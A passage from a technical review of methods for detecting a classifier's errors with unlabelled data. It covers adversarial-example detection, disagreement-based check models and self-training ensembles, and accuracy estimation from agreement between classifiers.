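(average *a*(*x*) over the inputs with the highest *a*(*x*)) − (average *a*(*x*) over the inputs actually answered),

where both groups contain the same number of inputs. A new confidence score can shrink this difference while every answer stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of an added component that reorders the scores without bringing the classifier any closer to the Bayes-optimal one. Such a component would improve error detection and leave the test error unchanged.

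The two goals also affect each other. When the confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, a classifier that learns the true probabilities better also tends to rank its answers better. But Rabanser and Papernot recommend different remedies for the two problems. They suggest using a larger model, or training the classifier to imitate a stronger one, if the classifier is too simple, and using scores that draw on richer features or on several models if the ranking is poor.

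The paper's formula for the classifier's own shortfall seems to contain a mistake. If the label 0 has a probability of 0.9 and the classifier answers 0, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.8, although no better answer exists. The exact bound proved in the paper may therefore be wrong. The ranking part uses a separate definition that doesn't have this problem.

### Detecting and classifying manipulated inputs

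A good detector provably yields a good classifier in one setting, that of adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier err. The best-known are images with changes too small for people to notice. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that detecting these inputs and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks if one ignores computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

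A classifier is robust on an input *x* at distance *ε* if it gives the right label to every input within *ε* of *x*. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within *ε* of *x*. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

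Given a detector that is robust at distance *ε*, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2. On receiving a possibly altered input *x̂*, the classifier takes these steps:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*, and give its label if it does not reject.
2. If it does reject, search all inputs within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and give the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, give a random label.

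Suppose the attacker moved the original input *x* by at most *ε*/2. Then *x* lies within the area searched, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted input. Any input it finds is within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and therefore within *ε* of *x*. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance of *x*, so the label must be right.

A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2 into a detector. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within *ε*/2. If an attacker moves *x* by up to *ε*, some point lies within *ε*/2 of both *x* and the altered input. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector either gives the altered input that label or rejects it.

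Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one bit of 000, the receiver gets, say, 010 and can correct it to the nearest valid message. If noise flips two bits, the receiver might get 011 and will know that something went wrong, but the nearest valid message is now 111. The code can therefore detect one or two flipped bits, but choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one.

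Tramèr used the theorem to check the claimed results of 14 published detection methods. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One method's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against changes of size 2.9. The theorem implies that a classifier could then reach 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the methods had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector, and other researchers later broke a number of them.

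The theorem supports the view that detecting errors and reducing them are the same goal, but less strongly than it might seem to. Step 2 of the construction requires a search through all the inputs near *x̂*, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a deep network. The resulting classifier therefore can't be used to reduce test error in practice, even though the detector may be fast. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related result for decision trees, in which detecting a hidden fault planted by an attacker can take far less computation than learning the tree.

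Tramèr's reply on computing time is that the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. These classifiers can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so more computing may not help them much. If so, a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as a claim of very robust classification. This is a good reason to doubt such detection claims, but it does not provide a usable classifier.

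The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary errors. The construction works because an adversarial example is close to an original that the classifier labels correctly. A night-time photograph of an aardvark that the classifier mistakes for a giant pangolin may not be close to any photograph it labels correctly. In that case, the search in step 2 can return a wrong label or no label.

### When no right answer is available

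Chen and colleagues point out that a correct prediction may be impossible when a test image shows an object that never appeared in training. For example, a camera might photograph an animal outside DeepFaune-SSA's 33 categories. All 33 would be wrong, so a flag on that photograph is certain to be right. This does not contradict the limit of 1 − 1/*K*, which assumes the true label is one of the *K* categories. Adding a "none of these" category would let the classifier answer correctly, but the team still wouldn't know what the animal was.

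A team may likewise be able to report a high error rate for a whole batch without being able to lower it, the possibility that Amodei and colleagues raised in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Suppose two classifiers choose among ten species, one from photographs and the other from sound recordings made at the same moment. Assume that they are equally accurate, that their errors are independent once the species is fixed, and that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine species. If each has accuracy *a*, they agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake, so their rate of agreement is

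*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/9.

If the two classifiers were each 90% accurate, they would agree about 81% of the time. If they agree only 10% of the time, the equation has a single solution, an accuracy of *a* = 0.1. The team can then report an error rate of 90% without labelling anything. But it can't improve the answers by combining the two classifiers, because each gives all ten answers equally often whatever animal is present.

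This result depends on the assumptions. Steinhardt and Liang note that error can't be estimated from unlabelled data without assumptions, because the true labels could be anything. They also show that independence alone isn't enough when the inputs carry no information about the label. If both classifiers answered "impala" every time, they would always agree, and their accuracy would be the share of impala in the batch, which the team does not know. In the example, the assumption that wrong answers are evenly spread rules this out.

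## Finding errors by training models to disagree

Comparing two classifiers' labels over a whole batch can give an error rate, as in the last example. Comparing them one input at a time shows which inputs a classifier may have misclassified. If the field team's classifier *f* labels a photograph "hyena" and a check model *h* labels it "jackal", at least one of them is wrong, so the team can flag the photograph. Ideally, *h* disagrees with *f* on exactly the photographs that *f* gets wrong.

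Chen and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to get *h* to agree with *f* where *f* is right, because both models learn from the same labelled set *D*. But *h* also tends to repeat *f*'s mistakes, which is the main way the approach fails.

### Shared errors

With two categories, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Write *e*(*f*) and *e*(*h*) for their error rates and *b* for the share of inputs that both get wrong. Then

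disagreement = *e*(*f*) + *e*(*h*) − 2*b*.

If their errors were independent, *b* would equal *e*(*f*)*e*(*h*). The covariance of the errors, Cov, is the difference *b* − *e*(*f*)*e*(*h*). Substituting it gives an identity that Chen and colleagues prove:

accuracy of *f* − agreement = *e*(*h*)(1 − 2*e*(*f*)) − 2Cov.

The left side is the mistake a team makes if it uses the rate of agreement as its estimate of *f*'s accuracy.

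Suppose two models, *f* and *h*, sort the same 1,000 photographs into "animal" and "empty". Each gets 200 wrong, and 100 of those errors are on the same photographs. The models therefore disagree on 200 photographs. Using the disagreement rate as an estimate of *f*'s error rate gives *f* an accuracy of 80%, which is correct. But if the disagreements are used to flag *f*'s errors, only 100 of the 200 flagged photographs are ones *f* got wrong, so precision is 50%. Recall is also 50%, because the 100 photographs that both models got wrong are not flagged.

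The next table keeps both error rates at 20% and varies only the number of shared errors.

| Shared errors | Photographs flagged | Implied accuracy of *f* | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 40 (independent errors) | 320 | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | nothing flagged | 0% |

When the models share all their errors, the team gets an empty list and an estimated accuracy of 100%. The team could not tell from the unlabelled data that the true accuracy is 80%.

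Missed errors and false alarms add up to 200 in every row, which is the number of errors *h* makes. With two categories, a list's score is the number of errors left after switching the answers on the list, and here switching them turns *f*'s answers into *h*'s. So a check model's list can beat the empty list only if *h* is more accurate than *f*, in which case the team might as well use *h*.

More categories offer a way out, because both models can be wrong in different ways. If the photograph shows an aardvark, *f* answers "giant pangolin" and *h* answers "porcupine", the disagreement correctly exposes *f*'s error. In general,

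|*W* △ *R*| = (errors of *h*) − (inputs that both get wrong with different answers).

The second term is what allows a check model less accurate than *f* to produce a good list.

Counting shared errors directly requires labels. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between pairs of models in which both give the same wrong answer. In its worked example, five models classify three inputs, which makes 30 comparisons. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them and different wrong answers in seven. Someone without labels would notice the disagreement in the seven, but couldn't tell the 12 from agreement on right answers.

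### Proxy risk

One way to get useful disagreement is to seek the most that a sensible model could produce. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, build check models with a technique for adapting classifiers to new data. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and a predictor turns those numbers into an answer. Training makes the answers accurate on the labelled inputs while making the encodings of labelled and new inputs hard to tell apart. If this works, what the predictor learned from the labelled inputs carries over to the new ones.

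They then train the check model further so that it maximises

(disagreement with *f* on *U*) − *λ*[(error on *D*) + *α*(distance between encoded *D* and encoded *U*)],

where *λ* and *α* are fixed weights. The penalty in square brackets keeps the model from disagreeing at random. Wherever the resulting model and *f* give different answers, the method flags an error. The overall rate of disagreement, called the proxy risk, serves as an estimate of *f*'s error rate.

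The reason for maximising is an inequality. For any check model *h*, the error rate of *f* is at most its disagreement with *h* plus the error rate of *h*. Let *P* be the set of models that satisfy the penalty well enough. Then

error of *f* ≤ (largest disagreement with any *h* in *P*) + (smallest error of any *h* in *P*).

If *P* contains at least one very accurate model, the largest disagreement is nearly an upper limit on the error of *f*. Chuang and colleagues' method resembles the KWIK learner, which answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, but it searches for a single dissenting hypothesis instead of keeping track of them all.

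The flags had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 0.885 and 0.985 on two digit tasks and two tasks with office objects. The accuracy estimates were also much better than those from a simple method based on the drop in average confidence. For ordinary digit classifiers, they were off by 7.3 percentage points on average, compared with 40.6 for the simple method.

The method relies on *P* containing only good models, but a very flexible encoder can let bad ones in. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with two categories drawn as clusters of points in a plane. A flexible encoder can bend the plane so that the new clusters line up with the old ones but with the categories swapped. The penalty is then zero, although the model gets every new input wrong. Such a check model would disagree with *f* exactly where *f* is right. Chuang and colleagues found a milder version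 in practice, where adding too many layers to a digit encoder raised its error on the new data by 19.8% compared with the best depth.

Matching the old and new data also causes problems when the categories change in frequency. If elands are rare in the training set and common at a new camera, making the two encoded sets look alike can push the encodings of some elands towards those of another species.

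### Self-training ensembles

Chen and colleagues build on this work but do not need a check model that is right about the new inputs. If an animal belongs to none of *f*'s categories, every check model will misclassify it. But if several check models give different answers, such as "kudu", "eland" and "bushbuck", most of them must disagree with *f*, whatever it answered. Chen and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of check models and retrain it on the suspected errors it finds.

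The procedure is as follows:

1. Train *N* check models on *D*.
2. Run them all on every input in *U* and find their most common answer to each.
3. Put an input on the list *R* if that answer differs from *f*'s.
4. Give each input on the list the ensemble's answer as a pseudo-label.
5. Retrain the ensemble on *D* and the pseudo-labelled inputs, with a small weight on the latter.
6. Return to step 2 and build *R* afresh.

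After a fixed number of rounds, *R* is the list of suspected errors, and the share of *U* outside *R* is the estimate of *f*'s accuracy. The main experiments used five rounds, five check models (20 for product reviews) and a weight of 0.1.

The loop is the same as in ordinary self-training, but nearly every step serves a different purpose. Ordinary self-training aims for correct answers, so a wrong pseudo-label does damage, whereas here the pseudo-label only has to differ from *f*'s answer. If *f* calls an aardvark a giant pangolin, the pseudo-label can be "porcupine", and a check model that learns it will still disagree with *f*. The general version of the method allows a random label, as long as it isn't *f*'s. Ordinary self-training also typically labels all the unlabelled inputs, or all those on which the model is confident. Chen and colleagues label only the suspects, because they want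 disagreement on *f*'s errors and agreement everywhere else. Proxy risk encourages disagreement on the whole batch, which Chen and colleagues say is why it tends to underestimate accuracy.

Retraining helps for two reasons. The first is that the ensemble becomes more accurate. In one experiment, *f* was trained on plain handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on digits with coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M). About 94% of the pseudo-labels were right in each of three rounds, and the ensemble's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.5%. The second is that the ensemble's members agree more on the suspects already found but still disagree on the errors they missed. Two randomly chosen members disagreed on at most 4.8% of the pseudo-labelled inputs but on at least 26.5% of the missed errors that the ensemble got wrong.

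However, confirmation bias can return in a new form. If *f* is right about a photograph on the list, the photograph's pseudo-label must be wrong, and retraining on it makes the ensemble more likely to repeat the false alarm. The small weight and rebuilding *R* in each round make it possible for the photograph to leave the list, but don't guarantee it.

Chen and colleagues offer two ways of making the ensemble. With random initialisation, they train separate networks on *D* from different random starting values, then adjust each one for a single pass through *D* and *R*. This gives varied guesses on unfamiliar inputs but does little to adapt the networks to the new data. With representation matching, they start from one network trained to make the encoded old and new data alike, as in proxy risk. They continue training it on *D* and *R* with the same matching penalty, saving a copy after each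 pass to form the ensemble. These copies can be more accurate on the new data, but matching too strongly can make them too similar to each other.

### The theorem and its conditions

Chen and colleagues prove that the procedure finds most of *f*'s errors if the ensemble meets three conditions in every round:

- **It is accurate where *f* is right.** Let *ν* be the probability that a randomly chosen check model errs on an input that *f* gets right, P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *f*(*x*) = *y*). This must be small.
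- **It keeps disagreeing on the suspects.** Let *γ* be the probability that a check model agrees with *f* on an input already in *R*, P(*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) | *x* ∈ *R*). This must also be small.
- **It is accurate or varied on the missed errors.** Let *B* contain the errors outside *R* that the ensemble does not reliably classify correctly. The probability that two randomly chosen check models differ on them, *σ*² = P(*h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*) | *x* ∈ *B*), must be large.

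Variety is enough because the more an ensemble's members disagree with each other, the fewer of them can agree on any one answer. If two random members differ on an input with probability *s*, no answer can have more than √(1 − *s*) of the votes. For *s* = 0.5, this limit is 71%. A rule that flags every input on which fewer than 75% of the members agree with *f* would therefore flag such an input, even if no member gives the right answer.

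With that 75% threshold, the theorem requires *ν* below one half and *σ*² above 7/12, along with *σ*² ≥ 16*γ*/3. After enough rounds,

|*W* △ *R*| ≤ 4*ν*|*U* \ *W*| + *ε*|*W*|,

where *U* \ *W* is the set of inputs that *f* gets right and

*ε* = (16*γ* / 3*σ*²)(1 + 4*ν*(1 − *e*(*f*)) / *e*(*f*)).

Here *ν* and *γ* stand for upper bounds over all rounds, and *σ*² stands for a lower bound. The term with 4*ν* limits false alarms, and the term with *ε* limits missed errors. For example, if *ν* is 1%, at most 4% of *f*'s right answers end up on the list.

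The statement doesn't refer directly to how the new data differ from the old. That difference enters only through the conditions on the ensemble, and it isn't clear that real ensembles meet them. Chen and colleagues measured the three quantities on six pairs of training and test sets and call the conditions "roughly satisfied". *ν* lay between 2.2% and 11.1%, and *γ* between 0.2% and 3.8%. But *σ*² lay between 8.8% and 26.5%, far short of 7/12 (58.3%).

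The general theorem permits less variety if the threshold is higher, but this weakens the guarantee. For the digits on coloured backgrounds, the threshold would have to exceed 89%, and the guarantee would allow false alarms on up to about 30% of *f*'s right answers. For one of the office-object pairs, it would allow more false alarms than there are right answers, so it would be vacuous. The experiments instead used the majority vote or, in one comparison, thresholds of 50% and 40%, but the theorem needs a threshold above 50%.

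The analysis covers the worst case, and actual performance was much better. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the method can work than for assuring a team that it has worked on a particular batch. A team with no labels can measure *γ* but not *ν* or *σ*², because both depend on knowing which of *f*'s answers are right.

### Results on 59 pairs of data sets

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 59 pairs of training and test sets in five groups. In the digit pairs, the model trains on one style of digit and is tested on another. Office-31 contains images of 31 kinds of object, either shop pictures or photographs from two kinds of camera. CIFAR10-C contains small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The iWildCam pairs use camera-trap photographs, and the test cameras do not appear in the training data. In the Amazon pairs, the model classifies product reviews as positive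 or negative, with reviews of one kind of product for training and another for testing.

The table gives the average F1 for ordinary networks. Trust Score compares how far an input is from training examples of the predicted category with how far it is from examples of other categories.

| Group (number of pairs) | Softmax baseline | Trust Score | Proxy risk | Ensemble, random initialisation | Ensemble, representation matching |
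|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (12) | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.844 | 0.698 | 0.881 |
| Office-31 (6) | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR10-C (19) | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.850 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| iWildCam (10) | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews (12) | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

The ensemble with representation matching has the highest average in every group. Its lead over proxy risk is large on Office-31 but small elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report relative percentage gains, so their 4.4% gain for digits is the rise from 0.844 to 0.881.

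The same ensemble also estimated accuracy well. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points across the five groups, compared with 2.1 to 11.9 for proxy risk and 5.4 to 40.4 for the classifier's average confidence. On camera-trap images, the randomly initialised ensemble did even better, with an average error of 1.5 points.

The gap between the ensembles and the softmax baseline is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues set the softmax threshold on labelled data like the training set, so that the share of flagged inputs matched *f*'s error rate there. On new data, *f* makes far more errors but often remains confident, so this threshold can flag too few inputs. A badly placed threshold lowers F1 even if the scores rank the answers well, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better ranking. It does show a practical advantage of the ensemble, which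 needs no threshold chosen on old labels.

The scores also depend on the set-up. Chuang and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.9 for proxy risk on two Office-31 pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it averaged about 0.6 over all six. Chen and colleagues used different networks, included pairs on which errors are rare, and trained the check model on the test batch itself instead of on a separate set of unlabelled images from the new source.

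Choosing between the two ensembles takes some knowledge of the data. Random initialisation did much worse than proxy risk on the digit and CIFAR10-C pairs, where adapting to the new images works well, but better on Office-31 and iWildCam. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best results require prior knowledge, and a team without labels can't tell which ensemble works better by trying both.

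Every method does poorly on the Amazon reviews. These reviews have only two categories, so if *f* and the ensemble are both wrong about a review, they give it the same label and the ensemble doesn't list the error. The identity for shared errors probably explains part of the difficulty.

Removing parts of the method showed that both the ensemble and the retraining help. Average F1 on digits and CIFAR10-C rose with more check models and more rounds. A wide range of weights on the pseudo-labels worked. On digits, a proxy-risk check model scored 0.812 without the push to disagree and 0.844 with it. A majority vote of five such models scored 0.852, below the 0.881 of self-training.

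Retraining usually corrected an initial overestimate of accuracy. For the digits on coloured backgrounds, *f* was right 27.2% of the time. The first ensemble gave an estimate of 33.1%, and the retrained one 27.5%. Retraining improved the estimate on four of the six pairs for which Chen and colleagues give these figures. On the other two, the first estimate was already within 1.4 points of the true accuracy, and retraining made it somewhat too low.

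### When the check models are worse than the classifier

The digit and camera-trap experiments succeed for different reasons. Chen and colleagues report the check ensemble's majority-vote accuracy on three pairs of each kind. The last column of the table gives the F1 from flagging the whole batch, which is 2*e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the error rate of *f*.

| Test data | Accuracy of *f* | Accuracy of ensemble | F1 of its list | F1 if all inputs flagged |
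|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 27.2% | 94.0% | 0.990 | 0.843 |
| MNIST to USPS digits | 67.6% | 92.5% | 0.942 | 0.490 |
| SVHN to USPS digits | 54.5% | 67.5% | 0.794 | 0.626 |
| iWildCam, test set 1 | 46.4% | 39.7% | 0.787 | 0.698 |
| iWildCam, test set 2 | 46.9% | 42.7% | 0.800 | 0.694 |
| iWildCam, test set 9 | 34.0% | 24.5% | 0.787 | 0.795 |

On the digits, the ensemble finds *f*'s errors because it is a better classifier than *f*. Replacing *f* with the ensemble on MNIST-M would reduce the test error from 73% to 6%, so a team that could do this would have little reason to keep *f* and detect its errors.

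On the camera-trap images, replacing *f* with the ensemble would increase the number of errors. The ensemble is wrong on 60% of the first test set, but its F1 and accuracy estimate imply that missed errors and false alarms make up only about 23% of that set. The ensemble's remaining errors, about 37% of the set, are photographs that both it and *f* got wrong in different ways. This is good evidence that unlabelled data can help find errors without producing a more accurate model.

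On test set 9, flagging every photograph gives a slightly higher F1 than the method does, because F1 penalises indiscriminate flagging only lightly when most answers are wrong. The method still makes fewer mistakes, with missed errors and false alarms totalling between 27% and 29% of the batch, compared with 34% if the team flags everything.

These results also show that an ensemble can do well at one of the two tasks Chen and colleagues define, estimating accuracy, but much less well at the other, detecting individual errors. When *f* was trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and tested on the USPS digits, the ensemble's estimate of *f*'s accuracy was off by only 0.1 percentage points, but about 19% of the images were either missed errors or false alarms.

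The camera-trap classifiers in this test were very weak, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. False alarms matter more for a good classifier. DeepFaune-SSA makes about 100 errors in 1,000 photographs, so an ensemble that disagreed with 5% of the classifier's right answers would add 45 false alarms, compared with 20 for a classifier that makes 600 errors. The experiments don't show how well self-training ensembles would work at the accuracy field teams now expect.

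### Agreement with earlier versions of the same model

Training an ensemble takes several times as much computing as training one network. Li, Hu and Chen (2023), in *Confidence Estimation Using Unlabeled Data*, get a second opinion from the classifier's own past. They record its answer to every training image, labelled or not, after each pass through the data. An image's training consistency is the share of successive passes between which the answer stays the same:

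*c*(*x*) = (1 / (*T* − 1)) Σₜ 1[*ŷ*ₜ(*x*) = *ŷ*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *ŷ*ₜ(*x*) is the answer after pass *t*, *T* is the number of passes, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. An answer that keeps changing is suspect. In their tests on unlabelled images, this measure ranked errors better than the softmax score did.

Consistency can be measured only for images used in training, so Li and colleagues train the classifier to reflect it in its softmax probabilities. For each pair of images, they add a penalty if the gap in confidence, the top softmax probability, is smaller than the gap in consistency. If two images have consistencies of 0.9 and 0.5 but top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the penalty is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. A similar penalty on the labelled images uses the share of passes in which the classifier was right. The trained classifier can then score a new image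 in a single run.

On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.110 for ordinary training to 0.082. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.5%, which accounts for some of the fall. After subtracting the lowest value possible at each accuracy, the figure still fell from 0.065 to 0.049, so the ranking of answers also improved.

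A test on skin lesions shows the difference between detecting errors and reducing them more clearly. The task was to mark which parts of an image belong to the lesion. With 500 labelled images, the overlap between the model's marks and the true lesion hardly changed, from 0.822 to 0.823, but the average error rate among the answers kept fell by about half, from 0.0235 to 0.0119. The best rival method, which learned its confidence from labelled images alone, reached 0.0140. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-10, however, the method had a negligible advantage over averaging many runs with random parts of the network switched off.

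These results can't be ranked against those of Chen and colleagues, because Li and colleagues change the classifier whose errors they want to find, while self-training ensembles leave it fixed. Li and colleagues also draw their unlabelled CIFAR images from the same source as the labelled ones, so their tests give little evidence of how well the method would work on images from a new camera. Shared errors remain a problem too, because a classifier that labels a hyena "jackal" in the first pass and never changes its answer has perfect consistency on that photograph.

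### Work from 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether any newer method beats self-training ensembles at listing individual errors. Several recent papers develop the same ideas for whole batches instead. *ODD* (2025) improves on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that, like proxy risk, trains a model to disagree with *f* on new data. Such a model may disagree even on new inputs that closely resemble the labelled ones, where disagreement is a poor sign of error. ODD discounts disagreement on those inputs, which makes its upper limits on *f*'s error less pessimistic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) changes the loss used to train the disagreeing model. In 500 repeated tests on heart-disease data, the new loss made the model better at detecting harmful shifts from the unlabelled records of as few as ten patients.

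Chen and colleagues prove that agreement equals accuracy if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on new data, agreement ranked accuracies better on a set of cell images (rank correlation 0.979) than on a set of altered everyday images (0.926), although calibration was much worse on the cell images. Calibration is therefore sufficient but not necessary for trusting agreement on a batch, as the example with half the errors in common also shows.

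Recent evidence on finding individual errors is mixed. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) applies ensembles to aerial and satellite images that record many wavelengths at each pixel. The members all agreed on between 53% and 95% of the labelled pixels, depending on the scene. Where they disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% to 56% of the time. It would make sense for an inspector with limited time to check those pixels first, but about half of them would be false alarms.

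A second model that is easier to obtain can be too similar to the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared copies of a small language model whose internal numbers were rounded to different degrees. One copy answered multiple-choice questions, and a more heavily rounded copy was given the same questions. For the smaller of the two language models tested, disagreement between the copies detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the spread of the first copy's own probabilities. The difference was well within the margin of error.

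The best rounded copy changed only 15.8% of the answers, but the first copy was wrong about half the time, so changed answers alone could have revealed at most about a third of the errors. Heavier rounding produced more disagreement without adding information. The crudest copies answered almost at random and disagreed most with the confident answers, so one score based on them had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than guessing. Asking the first copy again with the answer options in a different order worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732. None of these scores involves training on unlabelled inputs, so they are a useful baseline for methods that do.

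*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) learns a confidence score from unlabelled questions. The method draws one answer to each question from a language model, then several more, and records whether each of these matches the first. It fits the score to those matches, so that scoring a new answer needs less repeated sampling. Across 36 combinations of model and data set, the score tracked whether answers were correct. But the score is trained to predict how often the model would repeat an answer, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time would get a high score.

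## What unlabelled inputs can guarantee

Consistently wrong answers are a difficulty for other kinds of model, not just language models. Without some assumption about the labels, unlabelled inputs reveal no errors.

Suppose that *f* has classified a batch *U* of 1,000 photographs. For any set *W* of them, some labelling of the batch makes *f* wrong on exactly that set, because it matches *f*'s answers outside *W* and differs from them inside *W*. The photographs and the answers are the same under every labelling, so a detector given only these has to return the same list of suspected errors each time. An empty list is perfect under one labelling and misses 1,000 errors under another. With two categories, every list averages a total of 500 missed errors and false alarms over all the labellings. Labels from the training set don't help either, unless something connects them to the new ones.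 Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a classifier that tells the digit 0 from the digit 1. If people swapped the meanings of the two symbols after training, it would be wrong about nearly every image, and no number of unlabelled images could show this.

Two kinds of assumption make guarantees possible. One is that several sources of evidence err independently. The other is that a single rule, from a class known in advance, produces both the old and new labels.

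### Three classifiers with independent errors

Suppose a team has three classifiers that sort photographs into "animal" and "empty". Half the photographs contain an animal, and each classifier has the same error rate on both kinds. The formula from Donmez and colleagues doesn't work when the two categories are equally common, but the team can count how often the classifiers agree. The first and second agree on 74% of the photographs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

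Assume that the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one classifier makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Write *e*ᵢ for the error rate of classifier *i*. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a*ᵢⱼ = (1 − *e*ᵢ)(1 − *e*ⱼ) + *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ.

Let *c*ᵢ = 1 − 2*e*ᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Multiplying out the brackets gives

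*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ = 2*a*ᵢⱼ − 1.

The three agreement rates therefore give *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first classifier:

*c*₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So *c*₁ is 0.8, which makes *c*₂ 0.6 and *c*₃ 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%, and the team found them without labelling any photographs.

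Two classifiers would not have been enough to determine their accuracies, because an agreement rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 90% and 80%, or of about 85% each.

Even with three classifiers there is a second solution, because *c*₁² = 0.64 also allows *c*₁ = −0.8. The accuracies are then 10%, 20% and 30%. These would be the true accuracies if someone swapped all the labels, and they produce the same agreement rates. To rule out this second solution, the team only needs to know that one of the classifiers is better than chance.

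### When errors are not independent

Shared errors do more damage because they can make the best classifier look like the worst. Suppose the first classifier is still right on 90% of photographs and errs independently of the others. The second and third are each right on 70%, but they learned from the same pictures and share 250 of their 300 errors in every 1,000 photographs. They agree with each other on 90% of photographs, and each agrees with the first on 66%. The same calculation gives the two weak classifiers an accuracy of about 95% and the good one about 68%.

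Nothing in the three agreement rates warns the team, since three equations in three unknowns leave no room for a check. A fourth classifier would give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies. Independence then requires

(*c*₁*c*₂)(*c*₃*c*₄) = (*c*₁*c*₃)(*c*₂*c*₄) = (*c*₁*c*₄)(*c*₂*c*₃),

and the team can test this on its data. But the test catches only uneven sharing. Four equally accurate classifiers that all share errors to the same degree would pass it, and the calculation would still overestimate their accuracy.

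Evidence suggests that language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, so replacing weak check models with strong ones may make it less safe to assume that errors are independent.

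*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern among 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A team that treated these models as independent judges would trust their agreement far too much.

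### From an error rate to a list of errors

The three-classifier calculation gives error rates but doesn't show which photographs the first classifier may have misclassified. To find them, the team has to go back to the individual photographs and work out how often each pattern of answers occurs when that classifier is right and when it is wrong. The next table shows these frequencies for the original example, where the classifiers are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

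| Pattern of answers | Photographs per 1,000 | First classifier wrong | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Only the third differs | 230 | 14 | 6.1% |
| Only the second differs | 150 | 24 | 16.0% |
| The first differs from the other two | 110 | 56 | 50.9% |

In the last row, for example, the first classifier is the only one wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6% of photographs and the only one right on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4%.

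Suppose the team flags the 110 photographs in the last row. These include 56 of the first classifier's 100 errors, so the precision is just above one half. Switching the flagged answers would correct 56 errors and create 54, so the total would fall only from 100 to 98. If a person checked and corrected the same photographs instead, 44 errors would remain. The team can therefore use the unlabelled data to find more than half of the errors, even though the data on their own allow almost no improvement in the answers.

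The table needs a stronger assumption than the rates do, because all three classifiers must err jointly independently, not just in pairs. Each percentage is also an average over every photograph with the same pattern. If all three classifiers are less accurate on night-time photographs, their unanimous answers on those photographs will be wrong more than 1.2% of the time. Dawid and Skene use a model of this kind to infer each item's label from their judges' answers.

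### Three views of one input

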